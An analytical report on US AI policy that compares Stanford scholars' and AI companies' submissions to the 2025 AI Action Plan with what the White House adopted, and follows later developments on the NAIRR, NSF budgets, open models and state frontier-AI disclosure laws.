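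Google asked for wide access to computing without naming the NAIRR or any other programme to provide it. Microsoft came closest to Stanford's request by supporting the CREATE AI Act. IBM, according to Axios, suggested either funding the NAIRR or writing a national strategy for shared computing and data. These companies give up little by offering such support. Microsoft told the government that it was investing more than $50 billion in American AI infrastructure in 2025, about 19 times the task force's six-year budget for the NAIRR. A national programme might also rent machines from cloud companies, and it would train people the industry could hire.

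Anthropic's silence probably does not reflect hostility, since its co-founder Jack Clark had worked on Stanford's 2021 blueprint for the programme. Anthropic devoted its filing to national security and the economy, and research computing may have fallen outside its priorities.

Stanford's research requests had wide support outside the big companies. Hourihan (2025), writing for the Association of American Universities, to which Stanford belongs, asked for more NAIRR money in the next budget, a law to authorise the programme and more funding for AI research. He also asked for faster visas for foreign AI talent, which the Stanford scholars had left out. Hugging Face (2025), a company that hosts open models, wanted the government to expand the NAIRR pilot, reserve some public computing for open-source projects and set standards for documenting AI systems.

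Many other commenters made the same request. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the comments of 721 organisations. Its *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) lists computing through the NAIRR as a main theme of the proposals on both infrastructure and basic science. The AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta founded, asked the government to formalise the NAIRR and to avoid export controls on open models. Officials could therefore have taken either idea from many commenters besides Stanford.

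### State law and disclosure

The scholars and the companies agreed that a patchwork of state laws creates uncertainty, but the scholars would have left states free to act while there was no national law. Axios reported that TechNet, a technology lobby group, asked for a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models until the country adopted national standards. IBM also wanted Congress to override state AI laws.

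There is a reasonable case for preemption. Developers sell the same frontier model across the country, so the strictest large state can in effect set the rules for everyone, and smaller companies have the most trouble complying with dozens of different laws. But the case depends on what replaces the state laws. Google wanted a unified national framework for frontier models, centred on national security, but gave little detail about what it would require. OpenAI proposed its voluntary partnership instead. Under either proposal, states could lose the power to regulate the most capable models before any comparable federal duty existed.

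Google opposed the kind of disclosure rule that Stanford wanted. It asked the government to oppose mandates that would expose trade secrets, let competitors copy products or show attackers how to get around a model's protections. It wanted policymakers to encourage model cards and technical reports instead, the documents in which developers describe their models, and called these "already an industry norm". Judging by the low scores in the 2025 transparency index, that norm has not produced much openness.

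How far Google and the scholars disagree depends on the type of information. Google's objection about trade secrets is serious for training data and methods, but much weaker for a plain account of a model's known risks and limits, which the scholars also wanted published. Google accepted that developers should tell business customers how they trained a model when those customers need this to comply with regulations. The scholars wanted policymakers and the public to have such information too.

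Anthropic's proposal was closer to Stanford's, though neither it nor OpenAI's would guarantee that the public learned anything. Anthropic ended its filing by urging the administration to find ways to "encourage" companies to say more about how they develop, test and secure their models, and it hoped for a common standard. OpenAI offered to share information with the government voluntarily, under strong protections for what it shared.

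None of the three companies asked for safe harbors for independent researchers. They supported government testing, which can happen under an agreement with the developer, which independent researchers may not have. The companies also did not propose a general system for reporting harm caused by AI. The closest proposal was Anthropic's plan for companies and intelligence agencies to share what they learned about malicious use. That plan would leave out harm from ordinary failures.

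The Institute for Progress found that frontier developers as a group concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and international engagement, and avoided ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks. Anthropic did address evidence of risks, but in the language of national security, and Platformer noted that it used the word "safety" only in connection with the AI Safety Institute. Use of that word is a poor way to tell the companies from the Stanford scholars, though, who used it once outside their footnotes. It occurs three times in OpenAI's filing, although Platformer's columnist counted only one.

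The companies and the scholars differed more clearly in what they wanted from government as a customer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all asked agencies to buy AI faster. Anthropic proposed finding every task in which federal employees handle text, images, audio or video and adding AI to it. OpenAI wanted temporary waivers from a security approval process that it said took 12 to 18 months. The scholars also wanted agencies to use more AI, but they asked for in-house experts so that the government would not have to rely on its suppliers to oversee the technology.

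## What the July 2025 plan adopted, and what has been done since

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025, a day after the deadline Trump had set in January. The three "pillars" of the 28-page plan are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Its recommendations to agencies are not binding. Trump issued three executive orders alongside it, on exporting American AI, speeding up permits for data centres and keeping "woke AI" out of the federal government.

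### Requests the White House largely accepted

The White House came closest to the Stanford scholars on open models. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archived copy of the text, contains no proposal to restrict the release of model weights. The White House left that choice to developers and promised a "supportive environment" for open models. It gave some of the same reasons as the scholars, including that academics need access to a model's weights for rigorous experiments, and that it matters which country open models come from because they could become global standards.

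Stanford HAI called this the strongest federal endorsement of open models to date, but few measures came with it. Of the five actions under the plan's heading on open models, three concern computing power and one concerns a general research strategy. Only the fifth is about the models themselves, and under it the Commerce Department would bring interested parties together to help smaller businesses adopt them. The White House did not take up the scholars' proposals for research on secure ways of sharing models or for benchmarks of responsible openness. It went further than the scholars on liability. They had opposed rigid rules for open developers, while the White House wanted a review of all Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, in case they relied on theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation".

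The White House also kept the chief AI officers. It recommended making their council the main place where agencies coordinate their use of AI, and it wanted agencies' security chiefs to consult the officers when responding to cyber incidents. The scholars had asked for officers who would both promote useful AI and protect citizens from harm, but the plan mainly develops the first role.

The plan urged federal agencies to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers, naming NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute), the Energy and Defense Departments and the intelligence agencies. This is close to Stanford's request for more expertise in government but narrower, because the recruits would mainly evaluate AI systems for national security risks. To fund part of this effort, the administration later asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget by about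 $16 million in 2027, to $27 million, and to pay for 34 new AI posts at NIST, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a budget hearing.

### Requests that came back in another form

The scholars had asked the government to establish and fully fund the NAIRR. The White House instead proposed a "lean and sustainable" operation to connect researchers with computing, models and data, much of it from technology companies. It did not mention public funding for computers.

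Its more original idea was a financial market for compute. Buying a lot of computing power often requires a long contract with one of the biggest cloud companies, which most academics and many start-ups can't afford. The White House proposed markets like those for commodities. A laboratory could buy computing for immediate use at the current price in a spot market, or agree today on a price for computing next spring in a forward market. Such markets could make small purchases easier and put idle chips to use. But buyers would still need money, and Allen and Taufer reported that most academic AI researchers have no budget for cloud computing.

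The White House offered more on government data. It recommended secure computing environments at NSF and the Energy Department, where researchers could work with restricted federal data, and an online portal to help them find it. The scholars had the same purpose but wanted the NAIRR to provide such data.

The plan also lists many research priorities, including new approaches to AI, automated laboratories, and work on understanding and controlling AI systems, but it gives none of them a budget. The scholars had asked for sustained funding, whereas a priority can be met by moving money from one field to another.

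The White House proposed an exchange that would quickly lend data scientists and software engineers from one agency to another. This would help an agency with a sudden need, but unlike Stanford's proposal to borrow experts from universities, it would not add experts to the government. The White House also wanted agencies to train employees to use language models, which is a different skill from judging whether a vendor's model works.

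Stanford had asked for adverse event reporting. The White House instead proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security, where companies and agencies would share intelligence about security threats to AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. It also wanted agencies to add AI to their guidance on responding to cyber incidents. HAI saw the center as a promising step toward adverse event reporting. The step would be small, because the center would deal with attacks and vulnerabilities. It would probably not cover a medical system that gave wrong diagnoses without being attacked, one of the scholars' own examples.

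The White House plan proposed a hackathon in which academics would look for security flaws in AI systems and test how transparent, effective and controllable they are. Participants would presumably have permission to test the systems. The Stanford scholars also wanted a safe harbor for researchers who test systems without an invitation, but the plan does not include one.

### Requests the White House left out or opposed

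The plan does not require developers to disclose anything to the public about their models. Its main new condition for developers is that the government should buy language models only from companies that ensure their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The White House also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on managing AI risks.

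The White House and the scholars wanted nearly opposite things on state AI law. The scholars proposed that federal and state officials share expertise. The White House told agencies that award AI-related funding to consider each state's AI rules and to limit funding where those rules might make it less effective. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI laws interfere with the commission's work. The plan says the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws but does not define "prudent", so a state legislature could not tell in advance whether a bill would cost the state federal funding.

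The plan recommends the faster permits and federal land for data centres, stronger grid, voluntary testing through CAISI and easier government purchasing of AI that the companies asked for. It also includes the stricter enforcement of chip controls that Anthropic requested and the support for open models that Meta wanted. The plan doesn't address copyright or skilled immigration, and it doesn't give OpenAI and Google the exemption they sought from state laws on frontier models. It omits OpenAI's proposal to require AI companies to give compute to public universities.

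HAI published its response on July 24, the day after the plan came out. Its five authors included Meinhardt, Zhang and King, who had signed the March submission. The group welcomed the support for open models, the NAIRR and scientific data, but thought the White House relied too heavily on the private sector to build and run research infrastructure. They counted 103 actions, about a third of them with no lead agency, and found no timetable for any action and no clear indication of whether it would receive new money. They also criticized the lack of a clear commitment to protect the public from fraud, discrimination, privacy violations and child sexual exploitation. On sexual deepfakes, the White House pointed to a law that Trump had already signed. HAI's response did not mention that the plan left out safe harbors and mandatory disclosure, both of which Stanford had requested.

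### The national research resource gets an operator

On September 2, 2025, six weeks after the plan, NSF invited proposals to run an operations centre for the NAIRR (*Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, 2025). The NAIRR had been due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026), and is now becoming a permanent part of NSF's work.

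The San Diego Supercomputer Center won the contest and will run the centre with its counterpart in Texas. The award is $35 million over five years, according to *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations*, the San Diego centre's announcement of September 1, 2026 (Bruch, 2026). The two institutions will build a single national portal, coordinate the organisations that supply machines and data, and train users.

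In 2023, the federal task force described a similar job but expected to pay an operator $55–65 million a year, while NSF's award averages $7 million. The difference shows how much smaller NSF's system is than the one the task force had in mind, but not that NSF is paying too little for it. The award pays for coordination and support, and most of the computing will have to come from existing federal facilities, universities and companies. NSF counts more than 25 private-sector partners and over 800 research projects since the pilot began in 2024. These figures don't show how much computing a typical project received or how many applicants got none.

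Congress provided $30 million for the NAIRR in 2026, according to a University of Colorado summary. A Senate committee had proposed the same amount for the pilot the summer before, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). The $30 million is about 7% of the yearly cost the task force estimated, not counting donated resources.

The CREATE AI Act, which would put the NAIRR into law, has also advanced. Senators introduced their version on April 29, 2026, with two Republican and three Democratic cosponsors, according to AIP's *Creating Resources for Every American To Experiment with Artificial Intelligence (CREATE AI)* (2026). In June the House Science Committee approved the House version 29 to 0. The support is broad, perhaps partly because the House version, as MeriTalk notes, involves no new appropriations. The bill will lapse, as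 the previous one did, unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department runs the administration's larger project for AI in science, the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by an order signed on November 24, 2025. The project is to link the nation's supercomputers, laboratories, AI systems and scientific data in one platform. According to the House committee's briefing, the goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Congress had already given the department $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI.

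The mission's connection with the NAIRR is still loose. Ashley Atkins, deputy director of the San Diego centre, said the operations centre was specifically aligned with the mission because it gives more researchers access to computing, data and training. An NSF spokesperson told Tech Policy Press that both were essential. Ellen Zegura, who heads NSF's computing directorate, called the agency's relationship with the Energy Department "a work in progress", FedScoop reported.

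In July 2026, NSF announced $400 million over four years for 20 automated laboratories that scientists can operate remotely, over $80 million for data infrastructure and up to $100 million for datasets, all to support the mission. The Action Plan had called for such laboratories. In August, NSF added a $100 million programme of state and regional computing hubs, which is closer to what Stanford wanted. But most of this money is for using AI in other sciences. The scholars had asked for that too, but they also wanted universities to be able to study and build advanced AI independently of the companies, and automated laboratories do little to help with that.

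### Science budgets

Over the same period, the White House twice asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by more than half. Congress refused the first request and had not decided on the second by early December 2026.

| NSF budget | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| 2025, enacted | $9.06 billion |
| 2026, White House request | about $3.9 billion |
| 2026, enacted | $8.75 billion |
| 2027, White House request | $3.96 billion |
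| 2027, House committee bill | $7.0 billion |
| 2027, Senate committee draft | $8.8 billion |

NSF could spend slightly less than the 2025 figure, because Trump cancelled $234 million of it that Congress had labelled emergency funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. The 2027 request leaves out a separate $900 million for an Antarctic research ship.

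The University of Washington's *Report for House Commerce-Justice-Science Approps Bill Now Available* gives the House figure, which would be a cut of $1.75 billion, or 20%. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* gives the higher figure. Republicans lead both committees, so the disagreement is not simply between the parties. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that the House and Senate have until December 11 to agree or extend the deadline.

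The White House request would cut AI less than most fields. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lowers AI spending from $965 million in 2025 to $655 million, a cut of about a third. In the chapter on AI, NSF promises to move the NAIRR beyond the pilot stage but gives no separate sum for it. The total for AI, $655.23 million, is exactly what NSF requested the year before in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. That was a small increase over 2024, but actual spending grew by half in 2025, so the same request is now a large cut.

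The overall cut would also affect AI researchers, because many of them compete for general grants. NSF expects to fund 7% of competitive proposals under the 2027 request, down from 18%. It also plans to close its directorate for the social, behavioural and economic sciences, where researchers who study how AI affects people can apply for grants. It would move some of the directorate's grants elsewhere.

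Michael Kratsios, the head of OSTP, defended these priorities before the House committee on July 22, 2026. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that Kratsios acknowledged federal research funding as a whole would decline in 2027. So far, Congress has come much closer than the administration to the steady funding the Stanford scholars wanted, although the administration endorsed several of their other requests.

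### American and Chinese open models

The government has not restricted open-weight models in the way the scholars feared, but Chinese companies still lead in them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published by Sebastian Raschka in December 2026, used benchmark scores to estimate that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was about three months behind the best closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

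The scholars had argued that restrictions would push users toward Chinese models. That may still be true, but American models are not ahead even without restrictions. American companies can release their best models openly but often choose not to, because they earn money by selling access. Raschka's estimate also measures only ability, so it can't show how many people have switched from American models to Chinese ones, which was the scholars' main worry.

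The US government has helped fund at least one alternative. NSF contributed $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to a project in which the Allen Institute for AI will develop fully open models for science. These models could give researchers more of the transparency and reproducibility the scholars valued than models released only as weights. But they are meant for research in fields such as biology and materials science, so they may not compete with Chinese models for general use.

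### Disclosure arrives through the states

The mandatory disclosure and incident reporting that the White House left out have come from state legislatures instead. *New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, from that July, describe the three main laws:

| State | In force | Main duties for large frontier developers |
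| --- | --- | --- |
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks; report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
| New York (RAISE Act) | January 1, 2027 | Publish safety frameworks; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

These laws go beyond the scholars' proposals in some ways, such as requiring audits and, in New York, allowing fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. But they cover far fewer cases than the reporting system the scholars described. A small company whose hiring software discriminates would not have to file a report, because the rules apply to large frontier developers. California's whistleblower protection covers insiders, so it doesn't replace a safe harbor for outside researchers.

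The federal government has kept trying to limit state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, though the order does not itself override any of them.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). According to Roll Call (2026), it would combine permanent legal status for the NAIRR and CAISI with safety rules for frontier models and preemption of many state AI laws. The Stanford scholars would get the NAIRR, but along with preemption, which they had not requested. The bill's value to them would depend on whether the federal safety rules were as strong as the state rules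 they replaced.

More recent bills in Congress take a different approach. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, covers three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, including one from Trahan. All three would create a federal regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. None had become law by December 4.
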